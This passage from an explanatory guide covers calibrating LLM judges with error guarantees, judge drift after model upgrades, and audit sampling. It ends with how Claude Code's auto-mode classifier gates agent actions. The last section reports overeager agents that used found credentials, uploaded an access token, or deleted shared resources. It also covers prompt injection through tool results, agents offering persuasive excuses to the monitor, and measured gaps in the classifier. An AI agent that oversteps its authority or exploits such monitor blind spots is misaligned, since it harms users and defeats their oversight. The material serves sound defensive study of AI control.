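3. At the strictest threshold, a program counts the accepted cases (*n*) and the wrong ones among them (*k*), then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. For 90% confidence, this is the highest rate at which *k* or fewer errors in *n* cases would still have a 10% chance of occurring.
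4. If the bound is within the chosen limit, the program tests the next threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.
5. In use, the gate accepts verdicts that score at or above the threshold and passes the rest to a stronger judge with a threshold of its own. If the last judge's score is also too low, the system abstains, and a person can decide.

Suppose the insurer labels 500 claims and wants at most 5% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, with 90% confidence.

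| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.2% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.0% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 280 | 8 | 2.9% | 4.6% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 340 | 13 | 3.8% | 5.5% | Fail |

The insurer keeps the threshold at 0.90 and accepts 56% of claims. The observed error rate at 0.85 is also below 5%, but 340 cases are too few to rule out a true rate of 5.5%.

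The 90% means that if many insurers each drew their own 500 claims and followed this procedure, at least 90% of them would get a threshold that keeps accepted errors within 5%. The others would have drawn an unusually easy sample and would have no way of knowing it.

The fixed order limits the chance of a lucky pass. Suppose 20 thresholds all break the limit and each has a separate 10% chance of passing. If the insurer tested them all, at least one would pass 88% of the time. The insurer could correct for this by dividing the 10% among all the thresholds it tries (a Bonferroni correction), but that makes every test much harder to pass. Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need this correction, because the program can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The insurer still has to correct for other kinds of repeated attempts, such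 as testing ten prompts on the same 500 claims and keeping one that passes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to a model's own answers, without a separate judge, so the insurer could use it on the model that decides the claims.

### How many labelled cases it takes

The smallest possible calibration set is one in which the gate makes no errors. If the true error rate is *α*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* accepted cases is (1 − *α*)ⁿ. For 90% confidence this has to be 10% or less, so

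*n* ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *α*)

A limit of 5% requires at least 45 cases with no errors, because 0.95⁴⁴ is 10.5% and 0.95⁴⁵ is 9.9%. Each error in the sample raises the number of cases needed.

| Limit on accepted errors | No errors seen | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 | 531 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 3,889 | 5,321 |

Reducing the limit on the error rate tenfold takes about ten times as many cases. A claim of 99.9% accuracy therefore needs thousands of labelled cases to support it, even if the gate makes no errors in testing.

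Only accepted cases count, so a gate that accepts 56% of claims needs about 80 labelled claims to yield 45 accepted ones. Even then, a gate with a true error rate of 2% gets through 45 cases without an error only 40% of the time. An insurer that wants to certify an error rate of at most 5% should therefore label a few hundred claims. It should also start the sequence at a threshold that accepts at least 45 of them, since one that accepts fewer would fail automatically.

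More labels can't remove the need to abstain. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a minimum abstention rate that applies to every gate. If a model is wrong at rate *μ* and each answer is either right or wrong, the gate must abstain on at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of cases to meet an error limit of *α*. A model that is wrong 24% of the time must therefore abstain on at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% limit.

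Only a score that ranked every error last could reach that minimum. In *Trust or Escalate*, GPT-4 disagreed with people on about 21% of comparisons between summaries, so such a score would have needed to hold back about 12% of them to reduce disagreement on the rest to 10%. A threshold chosen only because its observed error rate met the limit held back 42%. Better ranking could remove much of that difference.

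### Cascades of judges

A cascade starts with a cheap judge and moves to a more expensive one only if the first judge's confidence is too low. Jung and colleagues used Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. They calibrated on 500 cases at 90% confidence and repeated each experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. A run succeeded if the accepted verdicts in the test half matched human judgments at least as often as guaranteed.

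For summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the results were:

| Method | Cases accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, accept everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accept if its token probability is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rows accept nearly the same share of cases, but the threshold without a safety margin missed its target about half the time. A designer who tunes a threshold until the test errors look acceptable runs much the same risk.

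The cheaper judges handled more than half of the accepted cases. On chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. The cascade met an 80% target there while accepting 79% of cases, and GPT-4 decided only 12% of those. Higher targets reduced coverage quickly, and for the summaries, raising the target from 90% to 95% cut the accepted share from 56% to 29%.

Whether the cascade saves money depends on how many annotators the judge simulates. With one, the cascade cost about two-thirds as much as calling GPT-4 once per case. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much, and coverage rose only from 60.9% to 63.2%. An insurer would probably do well to start with one.

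### A guarantee that holds on average

*SCOPE* needs fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee. It accepts a threshold if the number of errors plus one, divided by the number of accepted cases, is within the limit. With a limit of 5%, that requires 20 accepted cases if there are no errors (compared with 45 above) and 40 if there is one (compared with 77).

In return, the guarantee covers only the average over all the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn. In tests with a 10% limit, the average error rate was between 9.7 and 9.9%. With an average so close to the limit, many individual splits probably exceeded it. A company that sets hundreds of thresholds might accept that, because the higher and lower error rates average out. An insurer with one gate has only one calibration set and should prefer the stricter guarantee.

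*SCOPE* also keeps the loosest threshold that passes, even if a stricter one failed. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the error rate of a threshold selected from the calibration data as a separate statistical question, so the simple plus-one rule may not be enough to resolve it.

*SCOPE* also introduces a new score for judges that compare two responses. Such judges often favour whichever response comes first, so the software asks the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and averages the probabilities. If the judge gives a response a 0.9 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, and the gate treats the verdict as doubtful. On one benchmark, this raised the share of correct rankings for a 14-billion-parameter judge from 70 to 78%. Simulated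 annotators reached 60% on the same benchmark and needed five calls instead of two.

### When higher confidence doesn't mean lower risk

*Trust or Escalate* assumes that people disagree with a judge less often when its score is higher. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this often isn't so. The guarantee also failed in their experiments, although testing in a fixed order should protect it even when the ranking is bad, because a bad ranking would only make the program stop early and accept fewer cases. Across four datasets and two cascades of newer models, simulated annotators reached the intended 90% success rate in only two of the eight combinations, and the lowest rate was 37% of runs. Some misses are due to the limited size of the test set, which can make a gate just inside the limit appear to exceed it, but that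 seems unlikely to explain a rate as low as 37%.

Their remedy is to train a small neural network to rank the verdicts. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under many selections of examples, and it learns to score verdicts that people agreed with above those they didn't. This raised the success rate in all eight combinations, but only the same two reached 90%. The network needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset. With five simulated annotators and five examples each, the method as described calls the judge 155 times per case, which few insurers would pay for on a $40 claim.

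The problem gets worse when a judge chooses among many candidates, such as ten policy clauses that might apply. The judge must divide its probability among all of them, so a low top score may mean either that it has failed to narrow down the candidates or that two of them fit almost equally well. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of thresholds for one judge. The stricter threshold had lower agreement with people in 14% of pairs when there were five candidates, and in 34% when there were 20.

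The method splits the decision into two stages. The first uses conformal prediction on labelled cases to find how long a shortlist must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, the shortlist has three entries if the judge's top three included the right answer in 90% of the labelled cases, with a small correction for sample size. The second stage picks one entry or abstains, using the upper bound and fixed order described above. With ten candidates and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two-stage method met its target in 95 to 97% of runs and accepted 64 to 72% of cases. A single-stage method with the same score met the target in 72 to 79% of runs and accepted 50 to 58% of cases.

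The target was only 81% agreement, because each stage was allowed to miss 10% and 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. A 95% guarantee would require each stage to be right about 97.5% of the time. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is more likely to contain the right answer when the second stage is more confident, an assumption the researchers checked only in experiments.

### Looking something up before abstaining

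A judge's confidence may be low only because it lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge whose first score is too low searches the web and judges again. It abstains only if its new score is below a second threshold. An insurer's judge could look up the weather on the day of a storm claim.

The gains were large where the judge lacked the relevant facts. With a 20% limit on errors, one small model judging answers to factual questions accepted 82% of cases, up from 7%. On easier trivia questions, a stronger judge went from 87% to nearly 100%. Searching lowered the judge's confidence in 14 to 29% of cases, and the second threshold is meant to block those verdicts. But with a 5% limit, the system accepted almost nothing on three of the four datasets, so the method is far from certifying the error rates an insurer would want.

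Searching for the best pair of thresholds also weakens the guarantee. The proof covers a pair fixed in advance, but the main experiments tried every pair and kept the one that accepted the most cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, there are up to a million pairs. Fully correcting for a million pairs at the study's 95% confidence would raise the minimum number of error-free cases needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 328. The researchers report a corrected version separately. In the uncorrected experiments, the average error rate stayed within the limit for every combination of models and datasets.

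### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit applies to accepted cases as a group. In the insurer's table, the 120 most confident verdicts included one error, while the 80 verdicts between 0.90 and 0.95 included four, or 5%. A customer whose claim scores 0.91 therefore faces a higher risk of error than the average across accepted cases. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many correct verdicts the gate holds back.

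The error rate can be low overall but high in a subgroup. If 40 of the 280 accepted claims concern storm damage and six of the eight errors are among them, the error rate is 15% for storm claims and under 1% for the rest. The insurer can certify each type of claim separately, but it then needs 45 error-free cases for each type, or 450 for ten types.

The guarantee also requires future cases to be exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution. A storm breaks this condition, as do customers who learn what the gate accepts. Replacing the model also breaks it, because the scores in the calibration set came from the old model.

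Two tests suggest that small changes after calibration do little harm, although neither involved a change as abrupt as a storm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one set of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but at the 90% target it accepted 32% of cases instead of 48%. The web-searching judge also stayed within its limits when researchers repeated its searches three months later, by which time more than half of the top results had changed.

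Finally, the guarantee limits disagreement with whoever labelled the calibration set, which limits errors only if the labels are right. The human experts in *InsClaimBench* averaged 97%. If one such expert labelled the insurer's claims, a flawless gate would appear wrong about 3% of the time, and no number of labels could certify an error rate of 1%. If the expert and the model misread the same clause in the same way, the error wouldn't be counted. The labels behind the main results for the web-searching judge came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference.

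Some cases may have no single right label. Jung and colleagues collected three to five extra human opinions on each of a set of chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of people chose the majority answer on cases the cascade had accepted, and 82% on cases where it had abstained. People therefore disagree more about the cases that reach a person, and a second handler might well decide them differently.

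## Keeping the gate accurate as models change

A threshold that kept errors within the limit during calibration can later fail to do so because of drift, a change in the gate's error rates after deployment. Drift can come from new kinds of claims, a changed judge or a new model producing the outputs. A new model is easy to overlook as a cause because it usually makes fewer mistakes than the old one and the judge hasn't changed.

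### Why an unchanged judge can get worse

As in the database-query experiment, a judge's error rates depend on which model's outputs it reads. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason from it consistently.

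*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged maths solutions step by step. All three caught errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that developers should measure a judge's false-accept rate on the model's own errors, because a judge that catches planted errors may still miss the ones the model makes.

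An upgrade can therefore increase the number of false accepts, even if the new model makes fewer errors. Suppose the insurer's new model makes 60 errors in 1,000 claims instead of 100, but the gate accepts 40% of them instead of 16%. If the gate accepts correct outputs at the same rate as before, false accepts still rise from 16 to 24.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
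| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 16% | 40% |
| False accepts | 16 | 24 |
| All accepted outputs | 800 | 843 |
| Accepted-error rate | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The upgrade reduces false accepts only if the gate passes less than about 27% of the new model's errors.

### Judging successive versions of coding agents

Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this effect on 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents fix real faults in open-source software. All 35 used the same simple agent program, mostly with different language models. On each of 250 tasks, three judges (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) read the fault description and the agent's proposed code change (its patch), then decided, without being able to run the patch, whether it solved the problem. Li compared their verdicts with the results of the software's own tests.

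The judges accepted many patches that failed the tests. The median false-accept rate across agents was 66% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini and 40% for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed patches, depending on the agent.

False acceptance rose with the agent's capability. Strong agents fail on different tasks from weak ones, so Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches on the same tasks. Measured this way, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its false-accept rate averaged 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The judges also accepted more of the strong agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling strong agents' correct patches from incorrect ones. The judges in the main test didn't see the agents' messages, so more persuasive descriptions from stronger agents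 are unlikely to explain the rise in false acceptance. When Li added those messages in a randomized experiment, average false acceptance hardly changed.

Li had also chosen 20 pairs of old and new versions before collecting any verdicts, which gave 60 comparisons across three judges. The improvement measured by the judge differed from that measured by the tests by an average of 3.8 percentage points. An update to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate by 0.4 points, but two judges' verdicts showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests did not confirm.

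### Why the old calibration can make the comparison worse

A developer who has labelled the old version's outputs knows how often the judge errs on them, and might use those error rates to correct the new version's score. The judged rate, which is the share of outputs the judge accepts, follows from the true success rate:

judged rate = false-accept rate + *J* × success rate

Here *J* is again Youden's J, the share of right outputs accepted minus the share of wrong ones. Solving for the success rate gives the correction:

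success rate = (judged rate − false-accept rate) / *J*

Suppose a judge accepts 85% of correct patches and 60% of wrong ones, so *J* is 0.25. The old agent solves 60% of tasks, and the judge accepts 75% of its patches. The correction gives (0.75 − 0.60) / 0.25 = 0.60, which matches the agent's true solve rate.

The new agent also solves 60% of tasks, but the judge accepts 70% of its wrong patches. The judged rate rises to 79%, a false gain of 4 points. Correcting it with the old rates gives (0.79 − 0.60) / 0.25 = 0.76, a false gain of 16 points, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies the error by four.

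If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, the correction would have helped. A real improvement from 60% to 70% would raise the judged rate by only 2.5 points, and dividing by 0.25 would restore the full 10. But the formula enlarges any change in the judged rate, whether it comes from a real improvement or from a change in the judge's error rates.

Correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error in Jiapeng Li's 60 comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of them less accurate. The judges' median *J* was only 0.19 to 0.38, so dividing by it multiplied errors by roughly three to five, including the random error in the estimated rates. To isolate the effect of random error, Li simulated judges whose error rates were the same for every version. With these judges, the correction increased the error by a factor of 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the real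 judges, so random error explains only part of the increase.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding during an outage after about 87% of its cases. On those cases, the old calibration raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

The tests are also an imperfect standard. A separate model, GPT-5.5, read the software maintainers' fix and disputed the test results for 23% of a sample of failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. It didn't dispute stronger agents' failures more often, so test errors probably don't explain the link with capability, but no human had checked the patches. The agents differed in more than capability, so the study doesn't prove that capability caused the change. A follow-up on eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, found an even stronger correlation of 0.94, but it used the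 same 250 tasks. The code and individual verdicts are private. Judges that can run the patches might do better.

A new model's habits can also change a judge's error rate. In tests with simulated shop customers, the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o was 9 points worse when measured by whether the shop's database ended up correct. Claude often used a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's written policy forbade but the database check didn't cover. When GPT-6 Sol rejected Claude conversations that had passed the database check, it cited this rule about a third of the time. An insurer should decide whether such a habit counts as an error before measuring the judge.

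### What a fixed test set can detect

Many developers watch for drift by keeping a set of old outputs with human labels and periodically rescoring them with the judge. Different scores show that the judge has changed, which is useful to know because a company that sells access to a model can update it without telling customers.

Yitao Li tested the method in *Who Drifted* (2026) by replacing one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 fixed outputs, one rescored for every five new outputs, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 new outputs. With 50 fixed outputs, rescored a quarter as often, the monitor detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of output.

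The choice of statistical test also affects how often false alarms occur. A common method compares recent scores with the original ones after every new result, and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. On chatbot answers, this gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Yitao Li used a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%, however often somebody checks the results. The observed rate was 3%.

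But a fixed test set can't reveal a problem with a new model, because it contains none of that model's outputs. In the upgrade example, the judge would score the old claims as before while the share of wrong outputs that the gate accepted rose from 16% to 40%. The fixed set can show that the judge hasn't changed, but checking whether it is still accurate requires labels on the new model's outputs.

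### The labelling trap

An insurer's claims handlers already label some new outputs, but only for escalated claims. In the earlier count of 1,000 claims, the handlers would see 150 and could find 44 errors. Nobody would look at the 800 accepted claims, which contained 16 errors. If that number rose to 50, the handlers might see no change in their queue.

Escalated claims aren't a representative sample of accepted ones, because the gate escalates claims that look doubtful. Their error rate is 29%, compared with 2% for accepted claims. Complaints are also a biased sample, since a customer who wrongly gets nothing may appeal, but one who is overpaid has little reason to.

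Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where a court can't find out whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who learn outcomes only for the people they accept, and calls it naive to measure unfairness on that group alone. The insurer has the opposite problem, since it learns least about the claims it accepts. It is better placed than the court, though, because it can pay somebody to check an accepted claim.

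*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how checking only the adverts a model flags can hide its errors. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the jobs that weren't remote, so it would have seemed very accurate to someone who checked only the flagged adverts. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short adverts that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once. The long adverts were for better-paid jobs, so a study using these labels would underestimate the pay difference between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. A larger set of adverts wouldn't help, because the model would make the same mistakes on the new ones.

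### Audit samples and reweighting

The remedy is an audit sample, in which people check randomly selected cases, including accepted ones, to measure the gate's errors. The simplest version gives every accepted claim the same chance of selection. If 2% of accepted claims are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain two errors on average, which is too few to learn much about where errors occur.

Stratified sampling gets more information from the same number of checks. The insurer divides its claims into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. It might check one in five large payments and one in a hundred small ones. It then has to weight each result by the number of claims that result represents, or the heavily sampled groups will distort the total.

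In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did this to check two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, which had marked 3,000 answers to financial questions. The judges agreed on 2,748 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements without seeing the judges' verdicts.

| Group | Answers | Labelled | Answers each label represents | DeepSeek's verdicts that matched the human's |
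|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagreed | 252 | 252 | 1 | about 60% |
| Judges agreed | 2,748 | 252 | 10.9 | about 94% |

The paper reports the 60% and a weighted total of 91.4%, from which the 94% follows. To get the total, multiply each group's rate by its size and divide by 3,000:

(252 × 0.60 + 2,748 × 0.943) / 3,000 = 91.4%

Without weights, the 504 labels would underestimate DeepSeek's accuracy at 77%, because disagreements make up half of the labels but only 8% of the answers.

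The sample also suggests that a gate that escalates only disagreements would miss around 60% of DeepSeek's errors. About 6% of the agreed verdicts were wrong, or roughly 155 answers, while DeepSeek was wrong on about 100 of the disagreements. The 6% estimate is based on about 14 errors in the sample, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 9%. It also depends on one person's labels.

Reweighting can lower an estimate as well as raise it. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a blind check of labels on 90 of 1,400 tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. The reviewers found two wrong labels, or 2.2% of the sample. Both were in a group of 149 tasks, of which they had checked 25, so weighting by group size gave an estimate of 149/1,400 × 2/25, or 0.85%. The researchers warn that groups with no observed errors may still contain some. Finding none in 40 random checks is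 compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

A large group with few checks is therefore the main source of uncertainty. In Farahat's audit, one advert sampled from the largest unflagged group could represent 300 adverts. If the insurer checks one in 300 small payments, each error it finds adds 300 to the estimated number of errors, so it shouldn't reduce checks on routine claims too far.

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, uses this method on a much larger scale. Its agency, CMS, draws a stratified random sample of about 37,500 claims per reporting period, and an independent contractor reviews them. Until 2002, the sample was about 6,000, which was enough for a national rate but not for separate rates by type of service. According to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, 6.55% of the money paid was improper in fiscal 2025, including payments where the provider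 never sent the supporting records. The rate was 3.15% for hospital inpatient claims and 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies.

Auditors should work without seeing the gate's decision, so that it doesn't influence theirs. Other details can influence them too. In Farahat's study, a reader was more inclined to label well-paid jobs as remote when the salary was visible, although the evidence was not conclusive.

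### What to log and when to recalibrate

An insurer can reweight an audit only if it kept the right records. Besides the outputs, score, rule and outcome, the log for each claim should include:

- the exact versions of the model, the judge and both prompts
- the claim's stratum and its probability of selection for the audit
- whether a person labelled it because of the audit, an escalation or a complaint
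- the human label, and any later correction.

The reason for each label matters because an error found through a complaint isn't part of a random sample. If the insurer adds it to the audit results, the estimated error rate will be too high.

Events such as a new model, a new judge, a changed prompt or new policy terms should trigger recalibration even without evidence of harm. New policy terms may also make the old human labels wrong, so the fixed test set needs new labels. A storm or a sudden change in the share of claims escalated should trigger an extra audit.

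The regular audit provides another trigger. The insurer can recalculate the upper bound on the error rate that it used to set the threshold, and act if the bound exceeds its limit. With a simple random sample of 200 accepted claims, a 5% limit and 90% confidence, the bound exceeds the limit once the audit finds six errors. But a gate whose true error rate is still 2% will produce six or more errors in about one audit in five. A sensible first response is to escalate more claims and enlarge the sample, and to change the threshold only if the larger sample confirms the problem.

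The insurer should also look at each type of claim separately. In Yitao Li's experiments, a monitor that combined all topics never detected a mild decline in a single topic, while separate monitors for each topic often did. Changes in single verdicts are weaker evidence of drift. When Jiapeng Li had the judges score 100 patches again, 9 to 14% of the verdicts changed, and some of those changes could have been ordinary variation between runs.

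### Testing a new model before release

The insurer can test a new model on live claims while the old one continues to make the decisions:

1. Run both models on the same claims and put both sets of outputs through the existing gate.
2. Draw a random sample of claims and have experts decide the right verdict and payout for each, without seeing either model's output.
3. For each model, count the false accepts, the false rejects and the claims sent to handlers.
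4. Set a new threshold using the new model's outputs, then check it on claims that played no part in setting it.

If the gate accepts "pay" from one model and "deny" from the other on the same claim, at least one of them is a false accept. Experts could label all these conflicts and a random sample of the remaining claims, then reweight the results. Labelling only the conflicts would miss the errors that both models make.

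Testing both models on the same claims keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison, but many labels may still be needed. Jiapeng Li gives an example in which two versions get different results on a quarter of tasks and their overall success rates differ by 5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in a pool of 300 tasks, a company has to label both versions' outputs on about 217 of them. To draw a conclusion about future tasks as well, it would need to label both versions' outputs on about 778 tasks.

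The judge's verdicts can reduce these numbers, but not by much. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the verdicts on all the tasks and corrects them with the labelled sample. This reduces the 217 to 202 and the 778 to 613, assuming a more informative judge than the ones in the coding study. In that study, with 80 labelled tasks, the method narrowed the margin of error by only about 5%. Concentrating the labels on tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts did not narrow it at all.

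For a gate, the number of false accepts matters more than the model's success rate. The insurer whose new model makes 60 errors instead of 100 may need a stricter threshold to keep accepted errors at 2%. It would then have to send more claims to handlers and compare the cost of those reviews with the benefit of the upgrade.

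## Gating the actions of AI agents

An AI agent takes a long series of actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending data, and a gate must accept, reject or escalate each one before it happens. Almost all are harmless, so asking a person about every one leads to approval fatigue.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran most commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and some turned the requests off. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, has a second language model decide in the user's place. Anthropic calls this model the classifier because it sorts proposed actions into ones to allow and ones to block.

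Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch two kinds of failure. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared server as a test copy. The company's incident log describes one agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. Blocking the action also helps if an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent read (prompt injection), or if the agent is pursuing a goal of its own.

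### One command's path through auto mode

One example from the log concerns branches, which are separate lines of work on the same software. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, such a command goes through four steps:

1. **The user's own rules.** A user can tell Claude Code always to allow, always to refuse or always to ask about certain commands. If a rule covers the deletion, it usually settles the matter.
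2. **Free passage for low-risk actions.** Reading a file changes nothing, and programmers can usually undo an edit inside the project folder with their version-control software. Claude Code therefore allows both without consulting the classifier, apart from edits to a few protected files. Deleting branches on a server is neither, so the command goes on.
3. **A fast filter.** The classifier answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it lets the command through, the command runs.
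4. **A reasoning check.** If the fast filter flags the command, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

Auto mode is designed to block this deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

The first step has an exception for very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, which many users had written to avoid being asked for approval. A rule like that would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier, so auto mode suspends it. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one set of tests, still apply. A narrow rule can also let through a harmful variant of a command that its author didn't think of. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes an optional setting that sends every shell command to the classifier instead.

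The classifier's instructions are to judge what an action would do, whatever form the command takes. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must consider the script's contents. In March, the default instructions listed more than twenty kinds of action to block, including sending internal data outside the company, switching off logging and releasing software to customers. They also listed a few exceptions, such as installing software packages already named in the project.

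Splitting the check in two saves money because the slow reasoning runs only on actions that the fast filter flags. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages object, so the second stage can only overturn rejections, unlike the second judge, which could only demote. It can remove false rejects and add false accepts, but it can't catch a dangerous action that the filter accepted. The first stage therefore has to be strict.

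### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code first removes the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier actions.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because an agent can make persuasive excuses, such as claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It withholds tool results because an attacker could plant instructions in files and web pages. The classifier can often judge an action without these results. For example, if something in a file leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can tell that the user never asked for this without seeing the file. A separate program scans the results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

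When the engineers included the agent's messages and results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. When they left out those and the user's messages too, it produced the fewest false accepts but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

With the results removed, the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. In another incident from the log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, though that job could have belonged to somebody else. If the agent names a job that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic's product documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a later rule for a similar case. If the target of a forced deletion appears only in an earlier result, auto mode blocks the deletion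 until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it.

Anthropic has since added some trusted context to the classifier's input, including the project's standing instructions, which users keep in a file called CLAUDE.md. When a command could discard unsaved changes to the software, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

More context doesn't reliably prevent false accepts. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested several models as checkers on actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The models wrongly accepted 58% of these actions with the default inputs, 62% with the results of earlier actions and 59% when the researchers added current details about the target. False rejects fell from 25% to 16%. Results varied widely between models. With both additions, Claude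 Sonnet 5's false accept rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. A company therefore has to test the inputs and the model together.

### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer way to do the task and not to work around the block. The agent in the branch example could list the branches it plans to delete and ask the user to confirm.

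This limits the disruption from false rejects, because the agent usually needs only one retry after each. If every block ended the session, a false-reject rate of 0.4% would stop about 55% of sessions containing 200 harmless actions, assuming the errors were independent.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the person. Any allowed action resets the first count but not the second. The limits are meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. At a false-reject rate of 0.4%, three independent false rejects in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three harmless actions, so a run of three probably has a common cause. Either the agent keeps attempting the same harmful thing, or the classifier lacks a fact, for example that a server belongs to the user's company. According to Anthropic's documentation, the cause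 is usually a missing fact. A person can tell which cause applies and supply the fact if it is missing.

The limit of 20 is more likely to catch a harmless agent. At the same rate, a session would reach it by chance after about 5,000 harmless actions.

Auto mode originally gave the agent a written reason for each block. This has changed since March. In most sessions the reason is now the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scores each action for severity instead of writing an explanation. The agent learns that it must try something else but has to guess what was wrong.

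The other change affects unattended sessions, where nobody is available to answer. Claude Code used to end these sessions once it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. The gate can only accept or reject actions in these sessions, so a company that wants a person to step in after repeated blocks has to arrange that itself.

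### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions. The first contained harmless actions from its employees' ordinary work. The second contained overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

| Test | Actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
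|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions stopped (false rejects) | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions let through (false accepts) | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
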